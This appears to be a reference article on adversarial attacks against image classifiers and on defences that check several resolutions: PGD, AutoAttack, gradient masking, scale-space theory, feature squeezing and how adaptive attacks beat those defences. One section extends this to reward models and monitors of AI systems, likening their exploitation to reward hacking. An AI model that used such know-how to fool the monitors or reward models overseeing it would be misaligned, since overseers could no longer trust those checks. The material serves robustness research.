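# Multi-resolution representations and the adversarial robustness of learned objectives

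## Adversarial attacks, learned objectives and the idea of checking several scales

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learned system's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Most systems have little of it. An image classifier that labels nearly every ordinary photograph correctly will usually mislabel the same photographs after an attacker makes changes too faint for a person to see. Similar failures occur in the models that score and supervise other AI systems. One family of proposed defenses examines each input at several resolutions or levels of description and accepts a decision only when the results agree.

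The best-known attacked image is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave it to GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs. The network labelled it "panda", with 57.7% confidence according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018). The researchers then moved the picture's colour values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

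The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly by optimization so that a model errs while a person's judgment of it stays the same. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cat and ship, with a budget of 8/255. The attacker may then change every colour value in a picture, each by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The L-infinity norm measures the largest single change, so papers write this limit as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the perturbation. Researchers usually grant the attacker white-box access, which means knowledge of the network's structure, its weights and the workings of any defence around it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under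 attack within the budget.

### How an attack searches, and how researchers measure it

Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. Nudging every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a nudge of 0.007 shifts the sum by roughly 1,000m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so tests on noisy pictures don't reveal the problem.

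A real network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given image it behaves somewhat like one, and the gradient gives the weights. The gradient here is the list of rates at which the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) changes with each pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step along its sign. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard attack:

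$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss L at the current image, given network weights θ and the correct label y, and moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any value outside the budget back within it.

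PGD can fail even when a network isn't robust, for example because the step size is badly chosen or because the network is so confident that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to avoid these failures. It runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss whose gradient doesn't vanish under high confidence; a method that looks for the smallest change that flips the label; and a random search that uses no gradient. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported in all but one, and in 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. A defence by Pang and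 colleagues shows why the variety of attacks matters. PGD with the usual loss left its accuracy at 89.48%, while the version with the new loss reduced it to zero. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimal test.

Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the lesson. The developer attacks each training image, keeps the correct label, and trains the network on the result. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, training looks for weights that minimize the worst loss an attacker could cause:

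$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With the perturbation budget fixed at 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Because a more thorough search can find more errors, any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Here the limit was fairly tight, since AutoAttack later reduced the network's accuracy only to about 44%.

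Progress since then has been slow. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier had 99.5% clean accuracy. Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from this small study that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their original labels. The practical ceiling on robust accuracy at this perturbation budget is therefore probably nearer 90% than 100%. Reaching it by adversarial training with current methods would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations by their estimate, or some 3,000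 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips, even though CIFAR-10 images are only thumbnail-sized.

### Robustness and masked gradients

A network can survive PGD because its decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the label changes, lies further away than the attack's budget reaches. It can also survive when adversarial examples exist nearby, if its gradients don't lead the attack to them. This is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients, and it makes a defence look stronger than it is. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained networks that show the difference between the two cases. All the attacks below have a budget of 8/255.

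| Network | No attack | One-step attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on one-step attacks (budget 16/255) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on PGD attacks (budget 8/255) | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |

The network trained on one-step attacks was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which robustness can't explain, and it lost all its accuracy under PGD. Its training had rewarded accuracy under one attack, and the easiest way to achieve that was to make the attack ineffective. Gomes notes that researchers have likened this to reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward while serving the intended goal worse. Masking can also be partial. Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence in the same tests, kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD but 39.0% under AutoAttack, so much of its apparent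 robustness came from masking, though some may have been real.

Designers often cause masking without meaning to. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. It came from operations with no usable derivative, randomness, and computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, staying within the attack rules set by each defence's designers. One simple method works against defences that first clean up the image and return something close to the original. The attacker runs the cleaning step as normal but computes the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged.

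Defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence they test. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Even without a full break, a defence is suspect if one-step attacks beat longer ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random guessing finds failures that gradients miss, or a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. An attack with no budget limit should always succeed, so its failure is also a warning sign. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all of these checks and still mask its gradients.

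Randomness needs a closer look, because some defences that compare scales also add random shifts or noise. If a defence alters each input at random before classifying it, a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation deals with this by averaging. The attacker samples many random transformations t, computes the gradient for each, and follows the mean, which works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

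$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

AutoAttack's version for randomized defences averages 20 gradients at each step. Averaging gradients began as a way to make attacks work in the physical world. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) altered 1,000 photographs so that a classifier would give each one a wrong label chosen in advance, even after random rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, 96.4% of the transformed views got the chosen label. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. These results were early evidence against multi-scale checking, since a single altered image fooled the classifier at many sizes. But attacks that had to work under a wider range of transformations generally needed larger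 perturbations, which is some encouragement for checking several scales.

### Why this matters beyond pictures

The same mathematics applies to learned objectives in general. A learned objective is a function trained from examples that determines what counts as correct or good. Classifiers are learned objectives, and so are reward models and monitors. Developers train a reward model on human preferences and use its score to train another model or select its outputs. A monitor reads another system's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags unwanted behaviour. When a developer trains a language model to score highly on a reward model, the training process searches for high-scoring outputs in much the way that PGD searches for high-loss images, even if nobody intends harm. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.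 The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* applies this to AI, arguing that a function which is right on virtually all natural inputs still isn't safe as the guide for an enormous search over unnatural ones. Reward models do fail under this kind of search in practice.

Stanislav Fort, who designed the best-known multi-resolution defence with Balaji Lakshminarayanan, argued in 2024 that attacks on vision are a small version of the whole alignment problem. People cannot write down how they recognise what they see, so they teach machines through labelled examples. Human and machine labels then agree on new photographs, even very noisy ones, but a deliberate search finds disagreement close to almost every image. Fort expects the same pattern with human values, which people also convey through examples and evaluators also check mostly on typical cases. In a space with very many dimensions, failures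 can be too rare for random testing to find but numerous enough that a search always finds one.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a toy experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that helps explain that last claim. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. The network made no errors on ten million random samples, but the boundary it had learned crossed the spheres along most of its axes, so it misclassified some points on each sphere.

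Researchers have long disagreed about how far more computing power can fix this. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, predicted that gradient descent would keep leaving such "squiggles" in learned functions, and that no realistic amount of computing would remove them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work given enough model capacity and data. The scaling estimates from Bartoldson and colleagues partly support both views. Their predicted curve flattens out near the human level, as Christiano's guess would suggest, but getting there would take an amount of computing that looks absurd for so small a task.

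The analogy is imperfect, mostly in ways that make alignment look harder. A vision researcher can state exactly which changes an attacker may make. A system optimizing against a reward model has no such limit, and its outputs need not stay near any example that a person has judged. Adversarial training also assumes that an image within 8/255 of a cat is still a cat, and there is no comparable rule for how good a situation is. A reader's comment beneath *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises both points and adds that human judgment may have its own adversarial examples. Fort doubts this for vision, except when people see an image only for an instant. The relabelled images in the Bartoldson study suggest that his view is a bit too strong, although one could reply that the pictures themselves had changed. The problem of small image perturbations remains unsolved after a decade, and *Position* (2025),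 a paper on adversarial research into language models, argues that the newer problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate.

### The proposal

Cross-level consistency is the requirement that a decision agree across scales, resolutions, network layers or levels of description. For each scale s, let A_s be the set of perturbations within the budget that produce a particular wrong answer at that scale. If the system accepts an answer only when every scale gives it, the attacker needs a perturbation that lies in all of these sets at once. Adding scales can never enlarge that overlap, but it may not shrink it much, because adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another, and the rescaled photographs above show that one image can fool a system at many sizes. If the system uses a majority vote instead, the attacker needs to produce the wrong answer at only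 about half the scales. Requiring every scale to agree makes false acceptances harder, but an attacker who just wants the system to reject a good input then has to disturb only one scale.

A high robust accuracy reported for such a system could have three explanations. First, the overlap may be empty for most inputs, in which case the robustness is real and the figure will hold up against any attack. Second, the gain may be partial, because shared perturbations exist but are larger, rarer or harder to find. Accuracy under a strong adaptive attack would then fall well below the reported figure but stay above that of the same network without the extra scales. Third, the extra scales may only have masked the gradient, in which case the advantage will disappear once an attacker averages over the randomness and finds a usable gradient through the combining rule. Unless the defence comes with a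 mathematical guarantee, a single successful attack can still refute the claim of robustness, however many earlier attacks have failed.

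## Scale-space theory and what blurring does to an attack

Whether one perturbation can fool a system at every scale depends partly on how that perturbation changes as the image gets coarser. The standard way to make an image coarser is to blur it, and computer-vision researchers worked out much of the theory of blurring in the 1980s. Their problem was that the edges and peaks a program finds in a signal depend on how much it smooths the signal first, and no single amount of smoothing suits every object. Witkin's *Scale-Space Filtering* proposed keeping the versions produced by every amount of smoothing. This family of increasingly blurred versions, indexed by the amount of blur, is called a scale space.

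For an image with brightness f(x, y), Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, defines the version with blur s as

$$L(x,y;s)=\iint g(\xi,\eta;s)\,f(x-\xi,\,y-\eta)\,d\xi\,d\eta,\qquad g(x,y;s)=\frac{1}{2\pi s}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2s}$$

Each new brightness value is a weighted average of the old values around it. This operation is a convolution, and the pattern of weights g is its kernel. Here the kernel is the bell-shaped Gaussian, whose width in pixels is σ = √s. The same family of images solves the heat equation, with s in the place of time:

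$$\partial_s L=\tfrac12\left(\partial_{xx}L+\partial_{yy}L\right),\qquad L(x,y;0)=f(x,y)$$

Brightness therefore spreads through the picture as heat spreads through a metal plate.

The heat equation also shows which parts of a perturbation survive. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, so it is enough to follow one set of stripes, cos(ωx), where ω is 2π divided by the wavelength in pixels. Its second derivative is −ω² times itself, so its amplitude shrinks at the rate ω²/2 and after blur s only the fraction e^(−sω²/2) is left. Computers have to approximate this on a grid of pixels. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, use a discrete version of the Gaussian that leaves the fraction e^(s(cos ω − 1)). With σ = 1 the two formulas give:

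| Wavelength of the stripes | Amplitude left, continuous Gaussian | Amplitude left, discrete Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.7% | 13.5% |
| 4 pixels | 29% | 37% |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 75% |
| 32 pixels | 98% | 98% |

A light blur nearly removes a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel but barely weakens one that varies slowly across the image. Because the blur doesn't completely remove any wavelength, a network that strongly amplifies fine detail can restore a blurred perturbation, unless rounding has already erased it.

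### What "no new structure" means

Scale-space theorists wanted a reason to prefer one way of blurring over others. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) lists a set of conditions. Blurring must be linear and must treat every position alike. Blurring by s₁ and then by s₂ must equal blurring once by s₁ + s₂. The kernels must all be stretched copies of one shape, and blurring must never strengthen a local extremum (a peak or trough in brightness). If the kernel also has the same shape in every direction, finite variance and some mathematical regularity, only the Gaussian meets these conditions. A real camera's blur meets the first two, but it satisfies the rule for combining blurs only in a conditional form.

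Koenderink (1984), in *The Structure of Images*, derived the Gaussian from a requirement he called causality, which is that every feature at a coarse level must have a cause at a finer one. He stacked the blurred images, with scale as a third dimension, and examined the surfaces of constant brightness. At a peak or trough, such a surface has to bulge towards the coarser levels. Otherwise the coarser image would contain a brightness value that can't be traced back to the finer image. This condition relates the change in brightness with scale to the sum of the second spatial derivatives. Treating all positions and directions alike then gives the heat equation, which is solved by blurring the image with a Gaussian.

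In one dimension, blurring never increases the number of local extrema, so the result is often summarized as saying that blurring creates no new structure. In two or more dimensions, the theorem is weaker. Lindeberg states it as non-enhancement: ∂ₛL ≤ 0 at every local maximum and ∂ₛL ≥ 0 at every local minimum. This follows from the heat equation, because the second derivatives at a peak can't be positive. Existing peaks sink and troughs fill, but new ones may still appear.

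Koenderink's paper says that the total number of extrema cannot increase, and for two-dimensional images that is wrong. Lindeberg (1992), in *Behaviour of image structures in scale-space*, describes a counterexample by Lifshitz and Pizer, in which a narrow ridge joins a high hill to a lower one. Blurring wears down the ridge faster than the broad hills, so a dip opens between them and the lower hill becomes a peak in its own right. A polynomial shows the same kind of event near a single point:

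$$L(x,y;s)=x^3-6xy^2-3xs+y^2+s$$

This satisfies the heat equation, with s measured from the moment of the change. Near the origin, the surface is level only where y = 0 and x² = s. There are no such points when s is negative and two when s is positive, a trough at x = √s and a saddle at x = −√s. *The Relevance of Non-generic Events in Scale Space Models* (2002) cites a proof by Damon that blurring should be expected to create such pairs in typical images of more than one dimension.

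So the theory doesn't show that every feature in a coarse image was present in the fine one. Even the one-dimensional theorem concerns only the number of peaks, and a classifier's decision needn't depend on that number. The simpler fact that the Gaussian's weights are never negative and add up to 1 matters more for attacks. It means that a perturbation whose magnitude is at most ε everywhere stays within that bound after blurring, though it doesn't necessarily shrink.

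### Pyramids and block averages

A full scale space is wasteful to store, because a heavily blurred image doesn't need all its pixels. Burt and Adelson (1983), in *The Laplacian Pyramid as a Compact Image Code*, dealt with this by discarding pixels as they blurred. Their REDUCE step computes each value of the next level from a 5-by-5 window and moves the window two pixels at a time:

$$g_l(i,j)=\sum_{m=-2}^{2}\sum_{n=-2}^{2}w(m,n)\,g_{l-1}(2i+m,\,2j+n)$$

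The weight w(m, n) is the product of a row weight and a column weight, each taken from the list (¼ − a/2, ¼, a, ¼, ¼ − a/2). With a = 0.4, repeated steps come close to Gaussian blurring. Five of them take a picture of 257 by 257 pixels down to 9 by 9. This stack of shrinking images is the Gaussian pyramid. To get the Laplacian pyramid, Burt and Adelson enlarged each level to the size of the level below it by interpolation, a step they named EXPAND, and stored only the difference:

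$$L_l=g_l-\mathrm{EXPAND}(g_{l+1})$$

Each difference image holds detail from roughly one octave of wavelengths. The differences and the smallest image together add up to the original exactly. This exact reconstruction is useful for compression but offers no protection by itself, because a classifier that receives the whole pyramid also receives the whole perturbation.

Some kernels can even amplify a perturbation. Burt and Adelson found that a = 0.6 gave the best compression, but this value makes the outermost weights −0.05. The absolute values of the one-dimensional weights then sum to 1.2, so a perturbation of size ε can reach 1.2² ε = 1.44ε after one REDUCE step in two dimensions. This kernel also violates the scale-space rules because, according to *Non-creation of local extrema and semi-group structure*, a one-dimensional kernel that never adds extrema must be non-negative and single-peaked.

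Plain block averages avoid this problem and make the arithmetic easy. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the CIFAR-10 format, consists of 3,072 numbers. Averaging each 8-by-8 block separately in each colour leaves 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. If every value moves up or down by ε independently and at random, the change in each average has a standard deviation of ε/√64, or ε/8, which is one brightness step when ε is 8/255. If an attacker instead moves all 64 values in a block the same way, the average moves by the full ε. The attacker can choose a direction for each block and colour separately, so each of the 48 averages can still move by up to ε in either direction.

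Averaging has therefore removed 3,024 directions of attack, all the patterns that cancel out within each block, and left the L-infinity budget on the remaining 48 unchanged. How much this helps depends on the pictures. If two classes differ by 40 brightness steps in some block average, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, an attacker limited to 8 steps can't push a typical example across, but could if the classes differed by only 10. Coarse features are safer when classes differ widely at coarse scales, but a picture of 4 by 4 pixels has lost much of what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

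### Adding coarse copies to a linear model

A designer can also keep the fine image and add coarser copies, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan did in their 2024 stacked-input classifier, which is a deep network. The derivation below, which is not from their paper, uses a linear model, where the effect can be worked out exactly.

Let x be the image and let P_r x be the same image after block averaging to r by r pixels and enlarging back to 32 by 32 by repeating each average. The model receives the copies for r = 32, 16, 8 and 4 and gives each its own weights w_r. Because P_r is a symmetric matrix, the score is

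$$\sum_r w_r\cdot P_r x=u\cdot x,\qquad u=\sum_r P_r w_r$$

This is a linear function of the original image, with weights u. Since P₃₂ changes nothing, w₃₂ alone can produce any u, so the extra copies add no new functions.

They do change how the model learns. Write G for the gradient of the training loss with respect to u. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to w_r is P_r G. One step of gradient descent with step size η then changes u by

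$$\Delta u=-\eta\sum_r P_rP_r\,G=-\eta\,(P_{32}+P_{16}+P_8+P_4)\,G$$

where the last step uses the fact that averaging the same blocks twice has the same result as averaging them once. The blocks are nested, so a pattern that is constant on 8-by-8 blocks passes through all four matrices unchanged and gets four times the update. The finest patterns survive only P₃₂.

| Pattern of weights | Directions | Size of update |
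|---|---|---|
| Constant on 8-by-8 blocks | 48 | 4 |
| Constant on 4-by-4 blocks, zero average over each 8-by-8 block | 144 | 3 |
| Constant on 2-by-2 blocks, zero average over each 4-by-4 block | 576 | 2 |
| Zero average over each 2-by-2 block | 2,304 | 1 |

If all directions would otherwise learn at the same speed, the coarsest will have covered 63% of the distance to their final values when the finest have covered 22%. The factor of 4 depends on enlarging every copy to full size. If the model received the small images without enlarging them, the coarsest patterns would learn only about 1.33 times as fast. Optimizers that rescale the gradient for each weight, such as Adam, would also change these numbers.

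When the training data determine a single best u, training for long enough reaches it with or without the copies. The copies matter if training stops early or if many settings of u fit the data equally well. In the second case, with a squared-error loss and a start from zero, gradient descent ends at the best-fitting u with the smallest uᵀK⁻¹u, where K is the sum of the four matrices. This quantity penalizes coarse weights a quarter as much as the finest ones, which gives the model a mild preference for coarse features.

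That preference might make the model more robust, but stacking doesn't guarantee it. The attacker changes one image and all the copies change with it, so the largest possible shift in the score is still ε times the sum of the absolute values of u. Stacking also doesn't enforce cross-level consistency, because the model adds up evidence from the four resolutions, and strong enough evidence at one can outweigh the others.

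### Are adversarial perturbations mostly fine detail?

Favouring coarse features would be a strong defence if attacks relied mainly on fine detail. Lindeberg gives some reasons to think they do. Networks often seem to classify objects by their surface texture, and networks that can learn the size of their Gaussian filters tend to learn small ones. He also takes networks' sensitivity to faint adversarial noise as indirect support, but this is weak evidence because a perturbation can be both faint and coarse, like the block pattern above.

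More direct tests give mixed results. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted attacks to chosen frequency bands and ran them against leading defences from a 2017 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The restriction improved attacks only when they kept the low frequencies (long wavelengths). Adversarially trained networks were about as vulnerable to these coarse perturbations as undefended ones, which suggests that much of their apparent robustness depended on the attacks being fine-grained. However, people could see the coarse perturbations at the competition's budget of 16/255.

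Training also affects which frequencies a network is vulnerable to. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training made networks better at handling high-frequency corruptions and worse at handling low-frequency ones such as fog. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset, with large differences between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet.

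These results are consistent with each other if attacks exploit whatever frequencies a network relies on. If the defender blurs the network's input, a white-box attacker computes gradients through the blur, and the attack shifts to the wavelengths that survive. So finding that attacks on an undefended network consist mostly of fine detail is weak evidence of how well the same network would do behind a blur.

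### Networks that work at unseen sizes

Scale-space theory has also produced image classifiers with a proven property: they can recognise objects at sizes absent from their training data. Lindeberg (2020), in *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, built the layers from Gaussian derivatives, which measure slopes and curvatures in a blurred image. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024), in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, write one layer as

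$$C_0+\sigma\,(C_xL_x+C_yL_y)+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(C_{xx}L_{xx}+2C_{xy}L_{xy}+C_{yy}L_{yy}\right)$$

where the subscripts on L denote derivatives and training sets the weights C. The factors of σ keep the response the same when the picture and the filter grow together. The network runs as several parallel scale channels, which share their weights and differ only in σ. Enlarging an image S times moves each response from the channel with width σ to the one with width Sσ. This is scale covariance. Taking the largest response over all channels then gives an answer that doesn't depend on size, which is scale invariance.

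The proof assumes a continuous range of scales. With a finite number of channels, the property holds exactly only for size changes that match the spacing between channels, commonly a factor of √2, and only within the range the channels cover. In practice the property holds fairly well. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) trained 18-layer networks on images of a single size and tested them at sizes from half to double. On a rescaled CIFAR-10, the networks scored 92.2 to 92.5% at the training size, about 7 percentage points above the earlier design, and their accuracy varied less across the other sizes. On STL-10, which has larger photographs, accuracy at the training size was 88.2 to 89.5%. The best versions lost no accuracy at double size, but accuracy fell by 9 to 11.5 points towards half size, which the researchers attribute mainly to lost resolution.

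None of this makes the networks resistant to attack. Resizing varies a single parameter, while an attacker can change thousands of pixel values independently. Exact scale invariance can even help the attacker. If F is the classifier and S resizes an image, invariance means F(S(x + δ)) = F(x + δ), so a perturbation that fools the network at one size also fools it at every other size when resized with the image. The channels aren't independent checks on one another, because they all use the same weights. Taking the largest response makes the problem worse, since the attacker may need to raise the wrong class's score in only one channel.

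### Distances and margins

Stéphane Mallat's scattering transform comes with a guarantee that covers every small perturbation. It passes an image through wavelets, which are short wave-shaped filters of several sizes and orientations, takes the absolute value of each output, and averages the result over a neighbourhood. To recover detail that the averaging removed, it applies wavelets to the absolute values and repeats the process. The filters are fixed in advance. Mallat designed the transform to change little when an image shifts or warps slightly, but it also never expands distances:

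$$\lVert\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\rVert_2\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

Here Φ is the transform and ‖·‖₂ is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The result holds because the wavelets and the averaging filter are scaled so that together they never increase the total squared size of a signal, and because taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart.

This rules out one way for a network to fail, which is to amplify a tiny input change layer by layer until it dominates the output. The guarantee says nothing about the classifier that reads Φ, however. Suppose a linear classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of w·Φ(x) + b. A perturbation can change this score by at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, so the decision is safe whenever

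$$\frac{|w\cdot\Phi(x)+b|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}>\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

The left side is the margin, the distance from the transformed image to the decision boundary. It has to be included because the size of the perturbation alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. Dividing every feature by 1,000 makes the perturbation a thousand times smaller, but it shrinks the margin by the same factor, so the same attacks succeed.

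The required margin for CIFAR-10 is large, about 1.74 with brightness measured from 0 to 1, because a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has length (8/255) × √3,072. If the transform leaves a cat and a dog a distance of 1 apart, at least one of them lies within 0.5 of any boundary that separates them, and the guarantee fails for that image. The transform might still shrink the perturbation enough that no attack on the image exists, but the inequality can't rule one out. Blurring has the same weakness, because it also never expands distances and can pull different classes together. To get a guarantee, a defender has to establish the margin for each image. Randomized smoothing does this by checking how consistently a classifier answers on noisy copies of it.

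## Earlier image defences that compared or mixed resolutions

Before 2024, most designers who used several resolutions to defend an image classifier tested their defences against attacks but did not try to prove a margin of robustness. Some compared a network's answers on an image and on a simplified copy, and treated disagreement as a sign of attack. Others gave the network a view that was sharp around one point and blurred elsewhere, as in human vision.

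### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, started from the observation that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, which leaves an attacker a lot of room. Their detector runs one network on the original image and on several simplified, or "squeezed", copies. One squeezer rounds every colour value to fewer levels. Another is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. A third averages similar-looking patches across a wider area. If g(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and q_j is the j-th squeezer, the score is

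$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\max_j\,\lVert g(x)-g(q_j(x))\rVert_1$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The score is 0 when every copy gets the same probabilities as the original, and 2 when the network is certain of one class for the original and of another for a copy. The detector rejects any image that scores above a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that the detector would reject at most about 5% of them.

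The squeezers complement each other because rounding removes small changes to many pixels and the median filter removes large changes to a few. Across eleven kinds of attack, the best combinations caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST (handwritten digits), 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. These attackers knew the network but not the detector. Even against them, the CIFAR-10 detector caught only 21% of successful examples from the one-step attack and 55% from a repeated version of it, although these attacks changed colour values by only about 4/255 and 2/255 respectively.

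He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the squeezers against an attacker who knew about them. They searched for the shortest perturbation, by straight-line distance, that fooled the network after squeezing. To attack the median filter, they treated it as part of the network. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they checked after each step whether the rounded image was also misclassified, and restarted the search from several random points. They succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they attacked. The average perturbation had length 0.205 with the median filter, compared with 0.214 with no defence. Rounding to eight levels per colour raised the length to 0.945, still only about half the length of a perturbation that moves every value by 8/255.

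Simple arithmetic helps explain the difference. If a whole region gets brighter, its median rises by the same amount, so a median filter leaves a coarse perturbation unchanged. Rounding to eight levels spaces them about 36 brightness steps apart. A change that doesn't carry a value past the midpoint between two levels disappears, but one that just crosses it grows to the size of the whole gap. In an extreme example from Xu and colleagues, every pixel is slightly darker or lighter than mid-grey. A person sees plain grey, but rounding to two levels produces whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. They therefore proposed comparing squeezed and unsqueezed images rather than relying on a single squeezer.

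The comparison didn't help much against an informed attacker. He and colleagues added the disagreement score to the quantity their attack minimized, and found that the combined detector was little stronger than rounding alone. They also combined three detectors that other researchers had designed independently, and evaded all three with nearly as little distortion as the strongest one required. Examples built to evade one defence often evaded others too, so the sets of perturbations that beat each defence overlapped heavily.

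Xu and colleagues replied by running the same attack on their own MNIST detector, with a much stricter threshold (0.0029 instead of 0.3076). The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong answer would do, and on 24% to 44% when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong digit. Limiting each pixel's change to 0.3 of the brightness range cut the 68% to 1% and the rates for particular digits to zero. The strict threshold evidently made the attack harder, but the 1% figure probably overstates the protection, because the attack was designed to limit the total squared change rather than the largest single change. They also varied the rounding cutoff at random, which lowered the 68% to 17%. An attack on three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, though with larger and often suspicious-looking changes.

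An attacker may not need to know about the detector. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, strengthened standard attacks so that the network would be more confident in its wrong answer. An image well past the decision boundary tends to stay past it after squeezing, so the predictions before and after squeezing agree. On CIFAR-10, every attack reached 100% success at its strongest setting, but this took larger changes than today's usual budget allows. The repeated gradient attack needed about 0.07 of the brightness range, or 18/255, to reach 100%, and about 0.3 to produce a chosen wrong class. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) accordingly describes feature squeezing as powerful against attackers who don't adapt to it. That description still fits its use as a low-compute filter for attacks made without the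 detector in mind.

### Scale and spatial consistency in segmentation

Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, for example as "road" or "car", which gives many more answers to compare. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, tested two checks on street scenes. The scale check labels the image before and after a Gaussian blur and measures how well the two label maps match. The spatial check cuts out two random, overlapping squares, 512 pixels wide, labels each separately, and compares the labels in the shared area. It repeats this up to 50 times and averages the results.

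The attacker tried to replace the label map of the whole street with a picture of Hello Kitty or a single colour. Xiao and colleagues report detection as AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Both checks scored close to 100% when the attacker didn't know about them.

To attack the scale check adaptively, Xiao and colleagues added the blur to the network as an extra first layer. In several settings the AUC fell to 0%, worse than guessing, because the attacked images now looked more consistent than the clean ones. The drop varied by target in one set of tests, where the AUC fell to 0% for the Hello Kitty target under the two heavier blurs but stayed between 71% and 100% for the single colour.

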